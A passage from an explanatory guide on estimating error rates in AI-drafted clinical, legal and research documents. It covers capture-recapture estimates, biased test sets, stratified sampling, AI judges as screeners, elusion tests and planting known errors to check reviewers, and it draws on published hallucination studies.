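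The mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders in the 1970s. If two readers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab*/*c*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that this estimate is usually close when a text has many errors, but for readers as good as A and B, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the text has more than 150 errors.

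A version by Chapman works better with small numbers:

(*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*c* + 1) − 1

For A and B it gives 14.9, with a standard error of 1.2, so the true total could plausibly be 17. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) used it on two automated searches of a sample of 2,000 prediction markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 flagged by both, and the estimated total was 91. The paper treats this as a test of the searches, not as a count, because the estimate is too low when two searches tend to find the same markets.

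Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations without seeing each other's work or the judge's scores. One flagged 15 as defective, and the other flagged 9, including 8 that the first had also flagged. Pólya's formula gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations. By that estimate, the two together found 16 of them, but the person who flagged 9 missed nearly half.

The estimate is too low when some errors are hard for both reviewers to find. Suppose the letters also contain ten wrong doses that can be found only by checking the pharmacy system, which neither reviewer can see. The counts are still 12, 10 and 8, so the estimate is still 15, but the true total is 25.

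Software engineers had the same problem when they used the method to estimate undiscovered defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions on real engineering data and found that they tended to underestimate the number of defects, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) recommends models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. In epidemiology, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly advises using at least three sources, because dependence between sources can't be detected with only two. For the hospital, a pharmacist with access to the prescribing system would be more useful than another ward doctor reading the same notes.

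The formula cannot estimate the reviewers' sensitivity if neither reviewer finds a major error. The group would then have to estimate it from minor errors, assuming it is similar for major ones, or plant some major errors. If each reviewer independently found 70% of major errors, the two together would find 91%, and the bound for the clustered letters would fall from 1.98% to 1.53%. The improvement would be smaller if the reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

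### Test cases unlike the live ones

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that real consultations are longer, messier and drawn from more specialties than the ones in their audit. The error rate also depended heavily on where the consultations came from:

| Source of the consultations | Notes | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded British consultations with actors | 228 | 43.4% |
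| Simulated American encounters | 180 | 28.3% |
| Invented scenarios with deliberate traps | 120 | 18.3% |
| Invented scenarios, written without knowledge of the traps | 37 | 13.5% |

The 31.3% figure is an average over this mix of consultations. With half British and half American consultations and no invented ones, it would have been about 36%. The researchers' trap scenarios produced fewer affected notes than the recorded consultations, so evaluators may be poor at predicting which cases a model will get wrong.

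A hospital can correct the mix by weighting the rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of live letters. This works only if the sample includes every kind, because weighting cannot account for one that was left out.

Suppose the group excluded patients who had stayed more than a month, because their files took too long to check, and these patients account for 10% of letters. Finding no major errors in a sample of the other letters limits the rate for those letters to 0.99%, but sets no limit for the long stays. In the worst case, every long-stay letter would contain a major error and the overall rate would be almost 11%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but a model is most likely to confuse an old drug list with the current one when the file is long.

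A random sample can include rare types of document and still show little about them. If 2% of letters concern patients who discharged themselves against advice, a sample of 300 letters will include about six. Even if none of those six has a major error, up to 39% of all such letters could still have one.

Some faults appear only in certain kinds of case. Two of the three products in Fox and colleagues' audit recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A test set of face-to-face visits would not have revealed this fault. Fox and colleagues also cite an evaluation at Oxford University Hospitals in which accuracy varied with the clinical workflow but not with which of four products was used. A result from one department may therefore not apply to another, even with the same software.

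### Samples heavy in hard cases

An unrepresentative sample can also make a model look worse than it is. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports that its author checked 500 machine translations from Pali and found major errors in 91 (18%). The set deliberately included many translations likely to contain errors, and the paper warns against treating 18% as the normal error rate. Zhang and colleagues' test conversations included unusually many cancellations and complicated dietary requests, and the researchers expect the gate to miss a smaller share of problems in ordinary orders. In the Veterans Health Administration study, two of the five visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks.

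If a sample contains too many hard cases, weighting corrects the error rate when the evaluator knows how common those cases are in live use. Suppose half of the 300 letters reviewed are complex cases, which make up only 10% of live letters. Reviewers find minor errors in 6 of the 150 complex letters and 1 of the 150 ordinary ones. The raw rate is 2.3%, but the weighted rate is 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.67%, or about 1%.

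A sample like this is more reassuring if it contains no major errors. As long as complex letters are at least as error-prone as ordinary ones, the live rate can't be higher than the rate in the sample, so the 0.99% bound is, if anything, too high. If a model fails a deliberately hard test, its vendor can fairly object when a buyer quotes the raw result as the rate for everyday work.

### Prompts tuned on the test letters

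Asgari and colleagues' two best prompts may be ahead partly by chance, as the earlier example of 18 equally good prompts showed. The prompts may also be tuned to the particular mock consultations, because the researchers used each experiment's results to plan later experiments.

This can happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose the hospital's model has 30 separate weaknesses, each of which causes a major error in one letter in 1,000, for a total rate of about 3%. A sample of 300 letters will reveal about eight of these weaknesses. The vendor fixes all eight, runs the same 300 files again, and finds no major errors. The other 22 weaknesses remain, so new patients' letters will have a major error rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the bound the group would calculate.

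No formula can estimate the true rate from the second run, because a clean result was certain once the vendor had fixed the faults in those files. The group has to test the final version on patients whose files nobody used for tuning. A much worse result on the new files is the usual sign that the prompt was tuned too closely to the old ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* carefully separated its test data from the data used to develop the judge. The researchers used 22 consultations for early exploration and another 65 to improve the judge's prompt automatically. Before that automatic search began, they set aside 151 pairs of notes from the remaining 47 consultations, and no optimiser saw them. They split the data by consultation rather than by note, so that the prompt could not be tuned on one note and tested on another from the same consultation. A hospital should likewise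 keep all of a patient's letters in either the development set or the test set.

### One draft from a model that varies

A language model can write two different letters from the same file, because most products choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Asgari and colleagues set it to zero and fixed the random seed, which makes the output nearly repeatable. Their results apply to a product with the same settings. If the live product uses a higher temperature, its error rate may differ, and the hospital would have to repeat the test with the live settings.

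With the right settings, one draft per file measures the average rate well, since each patient in live use also gets one draft, but it can't show that a particular file is safe. If the model makes a major error in one of every 20 drafts of a difficult file, a single draft will not contain the error 95% of the time, while ten drafts have a 40% chance of containing it at least once. A vendor that produces several drafts per file and submits the best one for review is testing a process the hospital will not use.

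Having the model write several drafts from each file would show how much its output varies, but it is an inefficient way to lower the upper bound. If clinicians check five drafts for each of 30 files, and the correlation between drafts from the same file is 0.5, the 150 drafts count as only 50 independent letters.

AI judges also vary between runs. Fox and colleagues ran their panel once, at a temperature of 1.0, and did not measure how much the results would change in a second run. They warn against treating a gap between two runs as a difference between products. Repeating the review on a sample of letters would be an inexpensive way to measure this variation.

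### Updates after the test

Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of the three products. They captured 121 of the notes in June 2026 and most of the rest in August, so their figures may combine different versions of the same product. Asgari and colleagues knew they were using a June 2023 release of GPT-4, but their paper appeared in May 2025, when newer models were in wide use.

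If the hospital's vendor replaces the model after three months, the 300 checked letters are a sample of only about 12,500 of the year's 50,000 letters. The new version may well be better, but the old sample can't show that. Changes to the prompt, the letter template or the connection to the patient record can also alter the error rate, even if the model's name stays the same. A hospital can ask the vendor to keep the same version for an agreed period and to announce every change in advance.

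An update to the AI judge can change the measured error rate even if the drafts stay the same. Fox and colleagues' pilot study used three reviewers from one older family of models, which upheld 37.3% of suspected errors. Their final panel upheld 10.5%. The notes and the search for errors had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the change of judges. A hospital that tracks its error rate over time should have the old and new judges check the same letters before it switches.

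The group can run its 300 old files through a new version overnight and see where the letters differ. That would catch an obvious fault, but to set a new upper bound, clinicians would have to check the new version's letters about patients whose files were not used to tune it.

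## Reading the published rates for clinical, legal and research documents

The hospital group can compare its clean sample with published checks of AI drafts. The rates in these checks differ widely. Physicians at one American hospital found hallucinations in 2% of the summaries they rated, while reviewers at another found them in 42%. Before using such a figure, a buyer needs to know what the checkers counted, how many of the errors were major, and how high the true rate of major errors could be, given the sample.

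### Clinic notes in daily use

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for two months in 2024. They produced 7,545 notes with it and checked 356 of the drafts. Each physician judged notes from their own clinic and graded the harm each error could do if left uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

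The physicians found hallucinations in 41 notes (11.5%) and omissions in 64 (18%). In 33 notes (9.3%), the draft misreported something from the conversation, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Taylor counts these separately as "accidental inclusions", although the conversation doesn't support them either. Including them puts the share of notes with unsupported content between 11.5% and 20.8%, depending on how many notes had both faults.

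The most relevant result for the hospital group is that 19 notes (5.3%) had an error graded 4 or 5. One was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. The upper bound is 7.7%, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 3.2% to 8.2%, so the sample rules out a low rate as well as a very high one.

That 5.3% depends on which grades count as major. Errors graded 3 included a false statement that a patient was on methadone and an instruction to increase a dose that contradicted the treatment plan. Either could change a patient's treatment, so the hospital group would call them major. Counting grade 3 as major would raise the number of affected notes to between 23 and 55, or 6.5% to 15.4%. Taylor's examples of grade 0 include advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave, yet all 41 hallucinations in the results are graded 1 or higher. Taylor apparently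 counted notes with only a harmless hallucination as having none.

The physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. Having been in the room, they knew the plan, which an outside reviewer might misread from a transcript. But it is easy to overlook a missing symptom when working from memory, and nobody measured how many errors the physicians missed. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most checked fewer than the 20 notes requested. With about 12 notes per physician and a correlation of 0.1 between notes from the same physician, the 356 notes would count as about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 9%.

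### Summaries of hospital records

A discharge letter condenses a whole hospital stay, so studies of summaries are closer to the group's own task. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot that began in August 2025 on a 24-bed unit. Every morning, 11 physicians received an email with AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients, which they could use or ignore. Hughes, writing for TechTarget, reports that the pilot covered 384 discharges and that physicians rated 100 summaries. They found hallucinations in 2% of these and omissions in 25%. They rated one a moderate risk of harm, but a later review concluded that it posed no risk.

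That one decision greatly affects the upper bound, which is 4.7% with one harmful summary in 100 and 3.0% with none. For 50,000 letters a year, the difference is more than 800 letters.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew 100 visits at random from about 202,000 at the University of California, San Francisco. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarised the doctor's note from each visit, and two emergency medicine residents compared the summary with the note. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. They classed statements that the note contradicts separately, as "inaccuracy", and found these in 10% of the summaries, some of which may also be among the 42%.

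To protect patients' privacy, the hospital had used software to remove identifying details from the notes, but the software also deleted some medical content. Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers described were guesses GPT-4 made to fill these gaps. Without those 15, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would have contained a hallucination. A hospital that gives the model complete records would not have this problem, though the model might still guess wherever a record is blank.

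A senior physician then scored each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7. Three scored 4 or more, which means they could cause permanent harm. Two were omissions, including one of an eye pressure measurement. The third was a hallucination in which GPT-4 replaced deleted text with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. If the three errors were in different summaries, the upper bound on the share of summaries with such an error is 7.6%. For hallucinations alone it is 4.7%, or 3.0% if the migraine case is excluded because of the deleted text.

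Nakano and Imura (2026) report more alarming results from a much smaller study, *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*. They checked 11 drafts at a hospital in Kyoto, using Asgari and colleagues' categories, and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and one major omission. Most of the hallucinations were contextual, such as an old assessment of a patient's abilities presented as current. A hospital stay with many repeated measurements gives a model many chances to make that mistake.

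Nakano and Imura don't report how many summaries had a major error, but it must be between three and nine, because there were 11 major errors, only nine summaries had any error, and none had more than five. Even if only three had a major error, a true rate below 8% would produce at least that many less than one time in twenty. This many errors in 11 summaries is enough to show that the drafts need careful correction, although 11 clean summaries would have shown almost nothing. The two researchers did the checking themselves, and they called an error major if it could cause problems in planning rehabilitation or handing over care, which is a lower threshold than permanent harm. Therapists corrected every draft before it entered the record.

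Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about a tool built into Epic, a widely used hospital record system. An AI detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. This averages about seven flags per 60-claim summary, so nearly every summary would have at least one if the flags were spread evenly.

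The large number of claims makes this figure look more certain than it is. Physicians had tested the detector on only five summaries, with 295 claims, and disagreed with it on nine. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms, or about 14.8% if all nine were misses. Five summaries are too few to show which is closer. The 11.79% also combines trivial errors with dangerous ones, so it doesn't show how common the dangerous ones are. Omissions may be the greater risk with this tool, because it read an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient.

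### Legal answers and legal citations

Legal research products search a database of law and give the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products on 202 questions between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim that the source did not support.

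LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on a little over one question in six, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on one in three. With 202 questions, the 95% interval for a measured rate of 17% is about 12% to 23%, so these results are inconsistent with a true rate near zero.

The definition of hallucination can change the published rate. Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. The link worked and the case existed, so LexisNexis could defend calling the citation "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense. At Thomson Reuters, one executive seemed to use "hallucination" to mean only invented cases and laws, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

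The ranking of the products also depends on whether the hallucination rate is calculated over all questions or only over complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, meaning that it either did not answer or cited no source. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated, about the same as for Westlaw (44%) and far higher than for Lexis+ AI (21%).

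Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word had stayed the same, about 26% of them would have contained an error. On that assumption, length explains roughly half of the gap between the two tools' rates.

Someone who did not know the original grades regraded 48 responses and agreed on 85% of them (kappa 0.77), so the labels are fairly reliable. The questions, however, were not a random sample of lawyers' work. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, and 22 contained a false premise. The results also describe products from early 2024, so they are good evidence against the vendors' claims at the time but weak evidence about their current products. Magesh and colleagues did not grade the errors by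 their consequences, so the study gives no rate of major errors.

The main evidence on drafting is still Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT models, all of which had been the free default in the browser. The GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations, so GPT-5.1's 6.57% is a large improvement. The rise from 1.23% in mid-2024 to 6.57% is probably real, because it is much larger than chance would explain and every model received the same prompts.

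One possible explanation is that newer models cite more obscure cases, which are harder to recall correctly. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited were landmarks with more than 500 later citations, while the median case cited by one GPT-4o version had only 105. But the GPT-4o models drew on the widest range of cases and had the lowest hallucination rate, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation.

Newer models also put more citations into each document, which a rate per citation does not reflect. Suppose a model invents 6.57% of its citations, independently of one another. Then 49% of its briefs will contain at least one invented case if it cites 10 cases per brief, and 74% will if it cites 20.

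The newest model in the experiment is GPT-5.1, so the results can't show how often current models invent citations. The fall in new court cases during 2026 is only weak evidence that the rate has dropped.

### References in research papers

A rate for research documents has to come from a sample that wasn't selected for its faults, so the Deloitte and EY reports can't be used to estimate one. Software can look up references far faster than a clinician can read a patient's file, so studies that check references can use very large samples.

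Suppose one paper in 200 contains an invented reference. A check of 300 papers could easily find none, but a check of 10,000 would find about 50, and the 95% interval would be roughly 0.37% to 0.66%. That is precise enough to compare different years or fields.

Even so, a large sample measures only the errors that the software can check for. A lookup won't catch a real paper cited for a result it does not contain, or an invented number in a table. The sample also usually includes papers written without a model. If a tenth of the papers were AI-drafted and all the invented references were in those, a rate of 0.5% overall would mean 5% among the AI-drafted papers. A consultancy deciding whether to let staff draft with a model needs the rate for AI-drafted papers.

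### How often people make the same errors

A major error rate of 2% or 5% is hard to judge without knowing how often human writers make such errors. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, measured error rates for models and human writers on the same patients. For 256 cases of acute poisoning from a Chinese hospital, two models wrote the senior physician's first ward round record from the earlier notes. Three emergency physicians then checked the models' records and the original ones against those notes, without knowing which were which.

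| | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| All errors per record | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 (2.0%) | 8 (3.1%) | 2 (0.8%) |

The models made 67% and 86% more errors overall than the physicians (fourth row), mostly because they left out more than twice as much. A vendor could still use the first row to claim that its model invents no more than doctors do, but that claim is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in fabrications between GPT-5.1 and the physicians runs from 0.13 fewer per record to 0.05 more, so the model could fabricate slightly more.

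The evidence on harm is confusing because the reported p-values do not match the printed figures. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if all the record writers were equally good. Zhu and colleagues report that dangerous records were significantly more common among the models (p = 0.02), but the printed counts of 5, 8 and 2 out of 256 give a p-value of about 0.16. They also report no significant difference in the average harm score per record (p = 0.38), but the printed averages and standard deviations imply a p-value well below 0.001. If the printed figures are correct, the models' records were more harmful on average, but the study can't show whether they were more often dangerous.

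Human baselines can also make doctors look worse than they are. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians compared model-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. The models made more omissions and inaccuracies, but hallucinations were just as common in the physicians' summaries, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. The researchers suggest that some physicians may have known things that were not yet in the notes. If a doctor adds a true fact from memory, a reviewer who sees only the notes will think it was invented. The same could have happened with the poisoning records, since the senior physicians had seen the patients and the models had not.

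Some comparisons measure quality by how much the text is edited. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 admissions. On average, they changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physician-written text, which the researchers took as a sign that the model's text was better. But senior physicians who reviewed the same material flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. Readers may leave fluent text alone even when it is wrong. At Davis, physicians made no changes to 143 of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, but Taylor could not infer from this that those notes were free of errors.

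Reviewers' preferences have a similar weakness. UA.News' *Doctors chose AI discharge summaries in 95% of cases* reports that physicians at Stony Brook University preferred the model's summary in 95% of 60 long hospital stays and found no significant difference in the harm that errors might do. Sixty stays are too few to detect a difference in rare errors. If doctors made a dangerous error in 2% of summaries and the model in 6%, the expected counts would be about one and four, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

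### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table lists the main results. Each study used its own threshold for a major error. The upper bounds assume that the documents are independent and that reviewers missed no errors.

| Source | Sample | Hallucination rate | Documents with a major error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 356 clinic notes | 11.5% of notes | 19 | 7.7% |
| Hughes (Stanford pilot) | 100 discharge summaries | 2% of summaries | 0, or 1 before the later review | 3.0%, or 4.7% |
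| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency summaries | 42% of summaries | 2 or 3 | 7.6% |
| Nakano and Imura | 11 rehabilitation summaries | 1.7 per summary | 3 to 9 | Up to 97% |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 256 ward round records | 0.24 per record | 5 | 4.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek | 256 ward round records | 0.26 per record | 8 | 5.6% |
| Yesil Science | 671 hospital summaries | 11.79% of claims | Not counted | None |
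| Magesh and colleagues | 202 legal questions per product | 17% to 33% of answers | Not counted | None |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | 92 legal drafting prompts | 6.57% of citations | Not counted | None |

Taylor's 11.5% is a share of notes and Yesil Science's 11.79% is a share of claims, so the products tested could differ greatly in quality even though the percentages are nearly equal.

Comparing the 2% from Stanford with the 42% from San Francisco is misleading, even though both are shares of summaries. The San Francisco residents checked each summary against the single note behind it and recorded even an unsupported reminder to return if symptoms got worse. Their study also used GPT-4, a 2023 model, on notes with deleted passages, whereas the Stanford pilot ran in 2025 on live records. The newer tool may well be better, but these figures can't show by how much.

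Reviewers use the word "hallucination" in different ways. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 mistakes in AI-written summaries of simulated patient records and called only one a hallucination. In that case, the summary said the doctor had raised a drug's dose because the patient's diabetes was worsening, but the record showed that the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the drug. Asgari and colleagues would have classified this error under causality.

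A product's name is also an unreliable guide. The Epic summary tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including its own summary. Results for that version are weak evidence about the Epic tools that hospitals use now.

Comparisons within a study are much more reliable, because the same reviewers apply the same rules to the same cases. Williams and colleagues also gave the 100 notes to an older model, GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in 64% of its summaries. The deleted passages affected both models, so GPT-4's rate, 22 points lower, is good evidence that it was better at this task. The models' higher omission rate in the poisoning study is similarly reliable, as is Westlaw's higher share of hallucinated answers in Magesh and colleagues' test.

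Small groups within a study can still mislead. Nakano and Imura found an average of four errors per summary for patients weakened by long inactivity and one for patients with bone and joint problems, but the first group had only two summaries.

These results give the hospital group reason to doubt its own review. At the 5.3% rate of serious errors that Taylor found, a sample of 300 letters would almost never be clean. Even at the 0.8% rate for physicians in the poisoning study, which counted only errors that could cause permanent harm, a sample of 300 would be clean only about one time in ten. The model may be unusually good, or discharge letters may be easier than ward round records, but it is at least as likely that the clinicians missed errors or set a high threshold for a major one. The group can test the last two explanations by planting errors of known severity.

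## Getting more from the same hours of expert review

A random sample of 300 letters gives the hospital group a valid upper bound. But if major errors are concentrated in a few kinds of letter, the clinicians spend most of their time reviewing letters that were very unlikely to contain one. Financial auditors and litigation teams also have far more documents than they can review, and they already use some of the designs that would help the hospital group.

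### Checking risky letters more often

Suppose 2% of the letters are risky, perhaps because the patient takes a blood thinner and had a long stay, and 5% of those contain a major error. In all other letters the rate is 0.01%. The overall rate is then

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

or about 55 letters a year, 50 of them in the risky group. A random sample of 300 would include about six risky letters, and 72% of such samples would contain no major errors. If the clinicians instead drew 150 of their 300 letters from the risky group, they should find seven or eight major errors there. They would find none only about one time in 2,000.

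Dividing those errors by 300 would make the model look about 25 times worse than it is. The weighting described earlier, for samples with the wrong mix of cases, corrects this:

estimated rate = w₁ × (x₁ / n₁) + w₂ × (x₂ / n₂)

The estimated error rate for all letters is the sum of w × x/n over the groups, where w is a group's share of all letters, x is the number of errors found in that group and n is the number of its letters checked. With eight errors in 150 risky letters and none in 150 ordinary ones, the estimate is 0.02 × 5.3% + 0.98 × 0%, or 0.11%. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and the groups strata. If the error rates are as assumed, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,400 letters drawn at random.

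The upper bound, however, rises. Finding no errors in 150 ordinary letters is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.98%, or about 970 faulty ordinary letters a year. Finding none in 300 randomly chosen letters gives an upper bound of 497 faulty letters of any kind. Checking more of the risky letters helps to find errors and estimate their number, but it is a poor way to rule out errors in the rest.

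An even split is also a bad default when errors are common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouped by the model's stated confidence. About a fifth of the answers were wrong. With 200 answers checked, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when every group supplied the same number of answers, and by 2.46 points when each supplied answers in proportion to its size. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so the equal split used many checks on small groups that hardly affected the overall accuracy.

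The model's stated confidence was often wrong, but that didn't bias the audit, because Choi and colleagues used it only to sort the answers. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise lets automatic scores determine which items people check, but calculates the averages from the human verdicts alone.

Auditors check all of their riskiest items instead of sampling them. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, these are items for which any sampling risk would be unacceptable, such as one large enough to misstate the accounts by itself. The auditor samples the rest, scales up the errors found in the sample, and adds the errors from the items checked in full. International standards are similar. According to Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, auditors often stratify by monetary value so that more of their effort goes to the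 largest items. A hospital could check every letter that starts or stops a blood thinner and sample the others.

The American standard also covers missing documents. If the auditor can't examine a selected item, and treating it as wrong would change the conclusion, the auditor needs other evidence. The hospital should apply the same rule to a patient file that nobody can find, instead of replacing it with an easier one.

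### When the risky group is the wrong one

If the letters labelled risky are no worse than the others, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise. When half the checks go to the 2% of letters labelled risky, checking 300 letters gives only about as much precision as checking 156 chosen at random.

The problem is worse if the label misses risky letters. Suppose the hospital's rule recognises only half of them. The other half, 500 letters a year with about 25 major errors, are then grouped with the ordinary letters. A sample of 150 letters from that group will contain no major errors 91% of the time, and the estimated rate will then be about 0.05%, half the true figure. Most of the remaining samples will contain one error. Because that error represents about 330 letters a year, the estimate jumps to more than six times the true rate. The estimates would average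 out to the true rate over many samples, but almost every individual estimate would be wrong.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, ran into this problem with credit card fraud. Only 223 of their 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. They tested three methods that sampled more heavily where a prediction model was unsure, but the model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. With 2.5% of the transactions checked, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of those 39 frauds made both the estimate and its uncertainty too small. The intervals fell short even though all three methods spread half of their sampling weight evenly over every transaction.

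A good risk score can still save a lot of work. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested an image classifier that was wrong 0.99% of the time. They sorted the images into strata and, within each stratum, favoured images whose classifier score suggested an error. Labelling 100 images this way gave an estimate as precise as labelling about 900 at random. On a small breast cancer dataset, choosing cases by a badly matched score alone was slightly worse than choosing at random. A hospital won't know in advance which of these two scores its own resembles, so it should still review a sizeable random sample of the letters it believes are safe.

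### Screening with an AI judge

An AI judge can also sort the drafts. Suppose the hospital runs one on 20,000 drafts, of which 0.1% contain a major error. The judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

| | Major error | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17 | 599 | 616 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 19,381 | 19,384 |
| All drafts | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

Clinicians who check the 616 flagged drafts will find 17 major errors if they miss none. In 616 randomly chosen drafts, they would expect to find fewer than one. But 35 out of 36 flags are false alarms, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 30 in a row may also dismiss a real error.

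The judge has also missed three errors, but the hospital doesn't know how many it missed. Suppose clinicians check 600 of the unflagged drafts and find no major errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.5% of unflagged drafts, or about 97, could still contain one. The hospital has found only 17 errors so far, so nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about drafts the judge passed. If one of the 600 did contain an error, it would represent about 32 drafts, and the estimated total would rise from 17 to 49.

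If all 1,216 checks had gone to random drafts and found nothing, the upper bound would be about 49 faulty drafts out of 20,000, lower than with screening. But those checks would probably have found at most one error. Screening is better for a hospital that wants to correct letters or learn how the model fails, and random checking is better if it only wants a low bound. To rule out ten or more errors among the unflagged drafts, clinicians would need to check about 5,000 of them.

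### How lawyers check the discard pile

In large American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the relevant documents from collections that can run to millions of pages. Software predicts which documents are relevant, and lawyers leave most of the others unread. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, they review a random sample of the discarded documents. This is called an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which Relativity's *Review validation statistics* calls the "error rate of the discard pile".

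*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which the elusion rate is between 0.06% and 0.81%, so the discard pile holds 60 to 810 relevant documents. The team has already found about 4,000, which is between 83% and 99% of all the relevant documents. The article describes this as more than adequate to defend in court.

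The same test is much less informative for the hospital. Its judge found 17 errors, and up to 97 may remain, so the share it caught could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. The lawyers' sample could not rule out hundreds of missed documents, but that was few compared with the thousands they had found. Major errors are so rare that even a low elusion rate can mean the judge missed most of them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, lists American court decisions since 2015 that discuss how to validate such searches. At least two of the decisions describe the elusion test. Some of the paper's authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software. Judges seldom set a pass mark. In lawsuits by Uber passengers in 2024, the court required the parties to disclose what share of relevant documents their search had found, but declined to set a required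 percentage.

Sampling only the discard pile can also make a search look better than it was, because it leaves the reviewers' other decisions unchecked. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant or not relevant, as well as those they never read. For the hospital, this would mean having a second clinician recheck some of the 599 flagged drafts that the first clinician cleared. A sample of the unflagged drafts would not reveal any flags that the first clinician wrongly dismissed.

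The second look should be blind. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) points out that estimates of what a search has missed are valid only if they rest on independent judgements, a condition that legal teams seldom meet. It proposes embedding blind assessments in the ordinary review. The hospital could shuffle the 600 unflagged drafts together with the 616 flagged ones and hide the judge's verdicts, so that the clinicians read them all with the same suspicion.

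### Planting known errors

A good estimate of the judge's sensitivity would narrow the range with much less expert time. If the judge catches 85% of major errors and has caught 17, there are probably about 20 in all. The hospital can test both the judge and the clinicians by planting errors in letters that clinicians have found sound. If the judge flags 85 of 100 planted errors, its true sensitivity for errors of that kind is at least 78% with 95% confidence. At 78%, the 17 errors would imply about 22 faulty drafts. The test letters should be copies about past patients, kept out of the system that sends letters, so that a planted overdose can't reach anyone.

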